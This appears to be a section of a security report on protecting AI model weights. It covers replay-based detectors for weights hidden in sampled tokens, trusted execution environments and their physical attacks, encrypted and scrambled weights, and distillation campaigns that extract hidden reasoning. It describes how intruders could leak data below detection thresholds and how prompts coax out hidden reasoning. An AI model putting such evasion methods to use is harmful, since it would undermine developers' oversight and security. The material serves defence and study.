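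The researchers measured this limit on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. They classed a token that was unlikely given the seed as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices before the random numbers were added, and "dangerous" if it was not. On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four, the hidden data came to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. The limit was slightly looser with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

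The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The rate is below 10⁻² (one honest token in 100) in the abstract, but 10⁻² per cent (one in 10,000) in the list of contributions. The lower rate is probably correct, because the paper's graphs show false-positive rates in per cent. The abstract may be missing a percent sign.

Even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is high when an alarm checks every token. In a later test, 250 honest replies from Qwen3-30B contained about 70,000 tokens, so that rate would produce about seven false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately did not specify how a provider should combine the evidence from many tokens, because an intruder might concentrate the theft in one account or spread it over thousands.

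### Adding up evidence across replies

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) addresses that problem with a detector that evaluates whole replies and keeps a running score. The detector first examines 250 honest replies, using half to set seven thresholds for mismatch size and the other half to estimate how often honest replies exceed each one. Because the sample is small, it allows for the chance that these estimates are too low.

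The score starts at 1. Once large mismatches become more common than the honest rate allows, the detector multiplies the score by more than 1 for each further reply that contains one and by less than 1 for each reply that doesn't. It keeps a separate score for each of the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

As long as the server is honest, the score behaves like the number of coins held by a gambler who starts with one and plays a fair or slightly unfavourable game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins, however long the game lasts, so the score adds at most 0.5% to the chance of a false alarm. The detector allows another 0.5% for a misleading set of calibration replies. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the provider checks after every reply and never stops.

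The researchers tested the detector on four models against two simulated intruders. One didn't know the seed, so it couldn't tell which token the verifier expected. The detector caught this intruder in all 1,000 test runs on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. It raised no false alarms in runs of honest replies.

The other intruder knew the seed and could make its changes resemble harmless mismatches. Each model was tested against this intruder at three leakage rates. The table shows the share of runs in which the detector raised an alarm within 250 replies, with leakage rates in brackets, in bits per token.

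| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0% (0.007) | 45.9% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 5.6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 1.7% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The detector did badly on the two models with the most harmless mismatches, which made it easier for the intruder to hide. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A rounding difference may change which parts the model uses and so have a larger effect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but unproven, because the four models also differ in other ways.

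The earlier detector did much worse on the same test. Against the intruder without the seed, it caught none of the attacks and raised a false alarm in every honest run. Against the intruder with the seed, it raised an alarm in 63% to 100% of the attacks, but also in 98% to 100% of the honest runs, so an alarm was no sign of an attack. The 2025 paper gave no rule for raising an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised one at the first "dangerous" token. The intruder without the seed caused many mismatches, but they were all only "suspicious", so none raised an alarm.

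This makes the 2025 limit less useful in practice. Half a per cent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token, but the attack without the seed leaked an estimated 0.12 bits per token from Qwen3-30B while producing no dangerous tokens. To keep leakage to 0.08 bits, a provider also has to act on an excess of suspicious tokens. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

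The results also give providers a good reason to keep the seed off the inference server, for example by having a separate machine choose the tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues doubt that the seed would stay secret from an intruder with full control of the server, and they treat the case where the intruder knows it as a stress test. Both simulated attacks also needed the accomplice to receive the model's probabilities for its most likely tokens. Some commercial interfaces don't provide these probabilities, which would block the attacks as tested but not every slower version.

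### Small secrets and diluted attacks

Stealing a large model would be slow even through the leaks that the detector missed. At two bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic is 500 billion tokens. A leak of 0.03 bits per token would carry about 1.9 gigabytes a day, so a 1-terabyte model would take nearly a year and a half to steal.

An encryption key is far smaller than a model's weights. A typical key has 256 bits, which at the same rate would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 replies of the length in the test. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key. Replay therefore isn't a substitute for the ordinary practice of keeping keys off machines that communicate with the outside world.

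An intruder could also tamper with only a few replies, whereas every reply in the experiment's attack runs carried hidden data. By the detector's own formula, 125 calibration replies can't show that fewer than about 5.6% of honest replies contain a large mismatch, even if none of the 125 does. An attack on 1% of replies would therefore probably go undetected. A provider could lower that 5.6% limit by calibrating on thousands of replies, and could keep separate scores for each account or machine so that honest replies from elsewhere dilute the evidence less.

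### When the traffic or the software changes

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the service remains similar to what it was when the provider calibrated the detector. A new kind of customer, a different chip or a software update can change the rate of harmless mismatches. The provider then has to recalibrate, and must first be sure that no intruder is already on the server. For a company that updates its software every few days, recalibrating could be a bigger burden than the computing the detector requires.

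Live services are also noisier than laboratory ones. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the replies branched at about 5% of the points they reached, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own equipment. The 2026 experiment processed one request at a time, which avoids a major source of this noise, so detection may take longer on a busy service.

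Providers could reduce the noise by making a model's calculations repeatable. Software can do this on a single type of chip, but many services use several types. Some services speed up their replies by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. The verifier has to reproduce that process too, and some versions of it let more data be hidden.

### Who checks the verifier

Replay moves much of the trust from the inference server to the verifier and its log. The method fails if an intruder can alter the log, leave replies out of it, or predict which replies the verifier will check. The verifier also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. But it is easier to protect than the inference server, because it doesn't serve customers and has to send out little more than its verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it almost completely from other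 networks, or having independent teams run several verifiers.

Making the verifier more independent of the server can weaken detection, however. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results when the verifier used the same chips and software as the server. When they combined honest replies from different types of chip, their standard score no longer reliably detected the smallest deviations on Qwen3-30B. But a verifier that shares the server's software may also share its flaws.

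Customers lose some privacy too, because replay requires the provider to keep their conversations. Rinberg and colleagues propose counting each account's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym, so that staff look closely only at accounts that exceed a set limit. The provider could then slow those accounts down, isolate the machine involved, or hold back a reply and generate it again.

Providers may adopt replay because it also finds ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded replies for weeks before the company noticed. In their tests, they could detect within 300 tokens that a server was running a cheaper, less precise version of a model. The water utility from the earlier example could use the same check as evidence that its answers came from the version it had approved.

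## Weights that run only on approved hardware

Replaying answers helps a developer guard servers that it runs itself. But some customers want the model on their own machines, often because their data isn't allowed to leave the building or the country. A contract can forbid them to copy the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it once the weights have left its data centre. Encrypting the file isn't enough, because a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and whoever administers the machine can normally read its memory. Computing on encrypted data is possible but far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs several minutes for one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

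The usual way to restrict weights to approved hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The weights are stored encrypted, and the chip sends a separate service evidence of its identity and of the software it is running. If the service accepts the evidence, it releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

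### What the chip provides

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a trusted execution environment (TEE) works on current servers. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software it loaded at launch. The attestation includes a "measurement", a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the software does. Anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.

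Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which receive their data and instructions from the server's main processor, so both need protection. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine on the main processor, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends that protection to the GPUs. NVIDIA's mode encrypts the traffic between the chips, but not the weights in the GPU's own memory. Access rules keep other software out of that memory instead (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*).

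### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for releasing keys. "WCM protects the model from the customer," says Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

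The manifest is a document that binds a set of weights to the conditions for unlocking them. It identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder signs it, and so does the custodian, who operates the service that holds the key.

Suppose the water utility wants to run a developer's model in its own control centre. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the manifest. When the utility starts the server, the software in the protected area asks the key service for a challenge, a value that works only once. The chips sign a statement containing the challenge, the software's measurement and a public key created for this launch. Because the challenge is new, nobody can pass off an old statement as a current one.

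The key service traces the signatures to the chip makers, checks for revoked certificates and compares the measurement with the manifest's list. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the model's key so that only the software that made the request can decrypt it. Someone who forwarded another machine's valid statement would receive a key they couldn't decrypt. The service must also have the correct manifest set in advance, or an attacker could write a more permissive one, sign it correctly and submit it with the request.

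Permission to use the weights expires unless the software renews it on schedule. If renewal fails, the software must stop answering and erase its key. The developer can therefore withdraw access, for instance after finding a flaw in software it had approved.

The public demonstration tested only the logic of these rules. The key service released a key when the request contained an approved measurement and refused when the measurement had been changed. An ordinary Python program, rather than a chip, produced synthetic attestation evidence. The key was a placeholder, and the program never loaded any weights. The specification's 91 automated checks also passed, but they used synthetic certificates and skipped the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

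OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers. That would be better evidence that the design works on real hardware, though it is the company's own account. Siddique describes the automated checks as a self-test, not independent certification.

### What each party still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the utility's administrators with the weights, but it has to trust the operator of the key service, who could release the key to the wrong machine. It also has to trust the software it approved. If that software includes a function for exporting the weights, the server can still export them, and it will pass attestation because it is running the approved software.

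The utility has to trust the developer's software with its data. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, or against an application that logs what customers send it. The utility and the developer can agree on which network connections the software may open and what it may record, but some customers may still want an outside audit or a look at the source code.

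The machines' operator shouldn't be able to read the weights or the data, but it can always switch the server off, so the owners of both rely on it for availability. Everyone also depends on the chip makers, because the key service may accept false evidence if a manufacturer's signing keys leak or its design has a flaw.

The GPU's protection also depends on the main processor's. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code. They would prefer accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory whatever software the host runs, and they cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that doesn't require trusting the main processor. They also found that current chips can't stop an attacker from extracting data by combining individually permitted operations.

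On NVIDIA's B300 systems, the host's operator manages the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer's attestation evidence doesn't cover the switch management software or the routes it sets up.

### TEE.fail and physical attacks

A TEE is supposed to protect data even from someone with full control of the machine's software, but it can fail against someone who can open the case. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Encrypting the same data can produce the same pattern each time, and the researchers used this weakness to extract the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. The device costs under $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf parts, according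 to SecurityWeek.

Earlier attacks of this kind, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and broke Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It could also defeat NVIDIA's protection without attacking the GPU itself. The researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys let attackers "run AI workloads without any TEE protections". This confirmed that the GPU's dependence on the main processor is a practical weakness.

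For a scheme like the Weight Custody Manifest, a stolen attestation key is worse than a single compromised server. An attacker could use it to sign a statement that an unprotected machine is running approved software, and the key service might then send that machine the key to the weights. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip made it or a thief did. Revoking the stolen key would help only after someone discovered the theft.

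In its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research extends to several recent generations of its Xeon processors but still excludes physical attacks of this type from what its protection covers. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, along with side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory patterns and the like.

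Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted memory.

TEEs can therefore stop a curious administrator, or a criminal who has broken into the host's software but cannot touch the machine. In a rented data centre, locked rooms and guards add some protection against physical attack. But a customer who owns the server can open it in private, so the same chip gives much less protection to a developer who distrusts the customer organisation itself.

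### Hospitals and devices in the field

Conference slides from the security company DigiCert describe an AI vendor that has to trust a hospital not to extract its model, while the hospital has to trust the vendor not to copy its patients' scans. A TEE could give both of them evidence by processing the scans where neither the vendor nor the hospital's administrators can see both the data and the weights. The scanner's manufacturer could use similar measurements to check that nobody had changed the device's firmware.

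Devices outside a data centre are easier to steal or open, and they may lose their connection. A disconnected device can't fetch new rules or receive notice that the developer has withdrawn its permission. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) therefore recommends treating access to the weights as a renewable lease, which ends when the device can't produce fresh evidence that it is in an approved state. Risky operations should wait until the hardware can protect what they use.

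A shorter lease improves confidentiality but reduces availability. A thief could use a stolen device for weeks if the lease lasted a month, but with a lease of an hour, a network failure could shut down the utility's model during a storm, when the operators need it most. A utility that accepts a short lease therefore needs another way to run its pumps when the model is down.

Small devices also have less computing power for protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on models that run on phones and other devices. It cites an earlier survey that found standard encrypted connections and several ways of disguising computations too demanding for the smallest controllers, though these can still use secure boot to start only approved software. The review also found that researchers' defences don't match the known attacks. Half of the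 defences protect the developer's intellectual property, which is the target in only about a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers concern inputs designed to mislead a model, which none of the defence papers addresses.

### How much speed it costs

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300. The delays arise when data or instructions move between chips, because each transfer needs encryption and some preparation. The total slowdown therefore varies greatly with the task and the software.

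| Task | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four or eight B200 GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a model on one B200 with unmodified software | About 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200 GPUs | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests at a low, fixed rate on a B300 | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
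| Continuous text generation on a B300, ordinary models | 13% to 14% | Yin and Wang |
| Continuous text generation on a B300, mixture-of-experts models | 25% to 28% | Yin and Wang |

Most of the larger performance losses in serving come from software written for unprotected chips. Such software sends the GPU many small instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. When they recorded a whole step of text generation and sent it as one instruction, the slowdown in a synthetic test fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one case by changing a single setting. Their improved loader cut the loading time for a 120-billion-parameter model under protection from 287 seconds to 8.4.

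The two teams' figures are compatible, since one measured carefully tuned systems and the other mostly measured systems before tuning. NVIDIA also reports minimal losses in steady use on the B300. But Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time for attestation or for starting a protected machine. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay for users and concluded that operators should measure their own models instead of assuming one standard overhead.

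Protection can reduce performance by a larger percentage on faster chips. With the same serving software, Yin and Wang found that it reduced performance by about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26% on the B300, because the B300 sped up the calculations but not the transfers. Unless the software improves along with the chips, operators will have more reason to leave the protection off.

### Encrypted files, scrambled memory and secure modules

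A developer can encrypt the model file without using special chips. Zhu and colleagues propose a format, CryptoTensors, that encrypts each tensor (a block of weights) with its own key and encrypts all of those keys with a master key. The file also carries the rules under which a key service may release the master key. A signed, readable header describes the contents, so existing software can still load only the parts it needs. Zhu and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, and because decryption happens at loading, it shouldn't slow the answers that follow. Someone who copies the file without the key can't use the weights. But once a customer has the key, the decrypted weights sit in ordinary memory, where an administrator can read them. The format would protect the weights better if the key service also required attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

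*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, June 2026) leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them in GPU memory. Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly stretches, so a thief who captures the raw contents can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers and moves blocks of memory to random places, while the serving software keeps a map of where they are. It also adds meaningless traffic to the connection between processor and GPU to slow down anyone copying data over it.

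Without the scrambling, researchers reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from captured memory in about eight hours, but they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time when it was used. The scrambling took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and they measured no slowdown afterwards. The tests used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They assume that the host's operating system and drivers are trustworthy, so CloakLM does not protect against a customer who controls the server and can read the map. It is meant to hinder outsiders who tap the hardware or reach the GPU's memory from another machine, and it could complement a TEE, which leaves that memory unencrypted. The reconstruction attack they tested tried different orderings of the captured blocks. A thief who could tell from the numbers themselves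 which blocks belong together would have far fewer orderings to try, so the result is better evidence about existing attacks than about attacks designed to beat CloakLM.

A dedicated secure module would keep the weights in specialised hardware built to resist tampering. It is the only one of the alternatives aimed directly at customers who might physically take the hardware apart. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it eighth in importance among priorities for AI security, and confidential computing fourth. The module is still a proposal, so nobody can say how much it would slow the model down. It would also need to do the calculations itself or work with an equally well-protected chip, because if it passed the weights to an ordinary GPU, a thief could attack the GPU instead.

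### Why an attested model can still be a bad model

Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may have loaded a poisoned model, and the chip protects poisoned weights the same way it protects good ones. Microsoft therefore separates evidence about the machine from evidence about the components it loads, and wants both before any key is released. The component evidence includes where each component came from, who built it, and on what system. A signature on the model file can establish part of that history.

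An unaltered model can also make bad decisions or obey a prompt injection. The injection arrives through the same interface as a legitimate request, so it doesn't change the measurement. Microsoft recommends having a separate program with fixed rules decide which of the model's suggested actions to carry out, and requiring independent approval or a physical safeguard for irreversible actions.

Keeping the weights secret can make these faults harder for the customer to find. The utility can test how the model behaves, but it has to rely on the developer or an auditor to inspect the model's internals. Attestation can then help confirm that the utility is running the version they inspected, if the evidence covers the weights as well as the serving software. The utility would also have to check the model's instructions, reference documents and connected tools, because a change to any of them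 can alter how the model behaves, even if the weights stay the same.

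## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

Vaults, approved chips and checks for hidden data protect a model's weights, but they don't stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it gets as a customer. In 2026, US developers and then the US government accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

### How one model learns from another

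Distillation needs a "teacher" model and a "student". In the simplest version, developers collect the teacher's answers to many questions. Training software then gives the student each question and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answer more probable, one token at a time. The software tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(sum of log p over all the tokens in the answer)

Here p is the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's next token. A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens it didn't output, which carry extra information. Outsiders usually see only the text.

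A teacher model can supply more than answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using its model Claude to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a student model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. Some rivals also had Claude grade the attempts and based the rewards on its grades.

Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which does little to help the model being trained solve the next one, whereas the trace contains the steps. Developers often hide the full trace and show customers a summary.

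Distillation is also an ordinary research technique. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, notes that prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Google's Gemini. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind, which often breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

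### From Anthropic's disclosure to the White House

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

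Anthropic linked the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the attribution plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the records.

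The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from US models. He also promised to share intelligence with US developers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

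Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was on par with models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Critics immediately accused Moonshot of distillation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Kratsios made the same accusation that month, Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports.

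### The September advisory

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A) that names six Chinese companies. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

| Company | Period | US models that the agencies name | What the agencies say it took |
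|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering and mathematics, among other skills, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation for its own models |
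| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning traces and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine versions of Claude and GPT | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

According to the agencies, companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through cloud providers, through services that combine access to many models, and through grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case a provider had started to tamper with them.

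The advisory gives much more detail about targets than about evidence. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the targeted models and skills but doesn't explain how the agencies know. It says DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data acquired by distillation, but it doesn't estimate what that data cost.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on its list existed. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it. These problems are a reason not to rely on the lists for details,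 but they don't undermine the main accusation, for which Anthropic's account is better evidence.

### China's replies

In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

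The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, this is a hedged claim about what Beijing knew. It doesn't mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns.

### How much of a model's ability gets copied

In a White House memorandum quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the memorandum, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, they perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost.

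Experiments in which developers distill their own models give a better idea of the size of the effect. DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on R1 described training a 32-billion-parameter student model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the student's base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, the resulting model solved 47.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%.

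Much smaller amounts of data can also help. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Gemini, and its score on the same contest rose from about 27% to 50%. So DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have been valuable even though they were a small share of the traffic Anthropic found. Both experiments used capable base models and measured narrow skills with clear right answers, which are probably the easiest skills to transfer.

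A student model also needs computing power. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on the compute available for training. Anthropic defends US limits on chip exports by arguing that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes distillation as one way Chinese developers try to make up for a growing shortage of computing power. The two arguments are compatible if copying reduces the need for chips without removing it.

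None of this establishes how much of the capability of Kimi K3, or of any other commercial model, came from US models. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, and the agencies go further, calling distillation the core. Only the companies that built these models could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the US models' outputs.

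A student doesn't necessarily acquire its teacher's safeguards along with its skills. Anthropic considers this the main danger, especially if the developer then publishes the weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI, and says the company distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The developer of a distilled model can add new safeguards, but a buyer such as the water utility can't rely on tests of the teacher and has to test the student.

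### Hiding the reasoning

US developers have put much of their recent effort into protecting reasoning traces. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an operation that had been trying to extract hidden reasoning since early July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models so that the models reproduced the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

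Prompts can also elicit reasoning from a model without revealing its hidden trace. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the original reasoning, but it can still serve as training data.

*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw that the security company Xint had found in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. A provider therefore has to protect reasoning both in the model's answers and wherever its software stores or reuses that reasoning.

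OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes its newer defences. O’Shei (2026) explains two of them in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. One program scans the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, in case they contain reasoning. Another ties each piece of reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a user edits an earlier message, the system drops the later reasoning, so the user can't ask the model to explain it under a new pretext.

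In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held for real attempts, a distiller who wanted a million reasoning traces would need fewer than two million attempts against GPT-6 Astra and about 500 million against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the tests covered only attacks that OpenAI's own team tried, and a new technique could succeed more often.

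OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given exact traces did better than those given summaries. This result supports hiding the traces, though students can still learn from summaries and final answers.

Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. It calls this early evidence, and the estimate can cover only the distillers it has recognised. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range for reasoning tokens, "10 to 100 times lower" than before. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports a false-positive rate under 0.1%. If that rate applied to single requests, a customer who sent 10,000 a day might have up to ten wrongly blocked.

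Honest users lose information too. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous system is doing. A reasoning trace doesn't always accurately explain why a model acted, but it often contains the first sign that something is going wrong. An operator at the water utility who could read that the model had misunderstood a sensor might stop it before it changed a pump setting, but a summary could leave out the mistake.

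### Finding the accounts behind a campaign

A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which could come from almost any business. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

This is why limiting each account's volume doesn't help much. By Anthropic's figures, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop many people who use a chatbot at work. Limits are more useful against the shared subscriptions that the agencies describe, where a few accounts run at full capacity all day.

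Providers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole enterprise. A legitimate company that has just automated a large task might match both descriptions.

Identity checks make it harder to replace banned accounts. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. Students and small companies now face more paperwork and delays, but a well-funded distiller can still hire a reseller with real customers.

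Providers may detect a campaign spread across several of them only if they share information. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes wider cooperation among US developers. The agencies want providers to combine records from model developers, cloud providers and resellers. That would make it harder for attackers to switch from one access route to another, but if one provider wrongly flagged an honest customer, the others could treat that customer as a suspect too.

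### Answers altered in secret

The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. A distiller who is openly blocked moves to another account, but may train on slightly worse answers without noticing.

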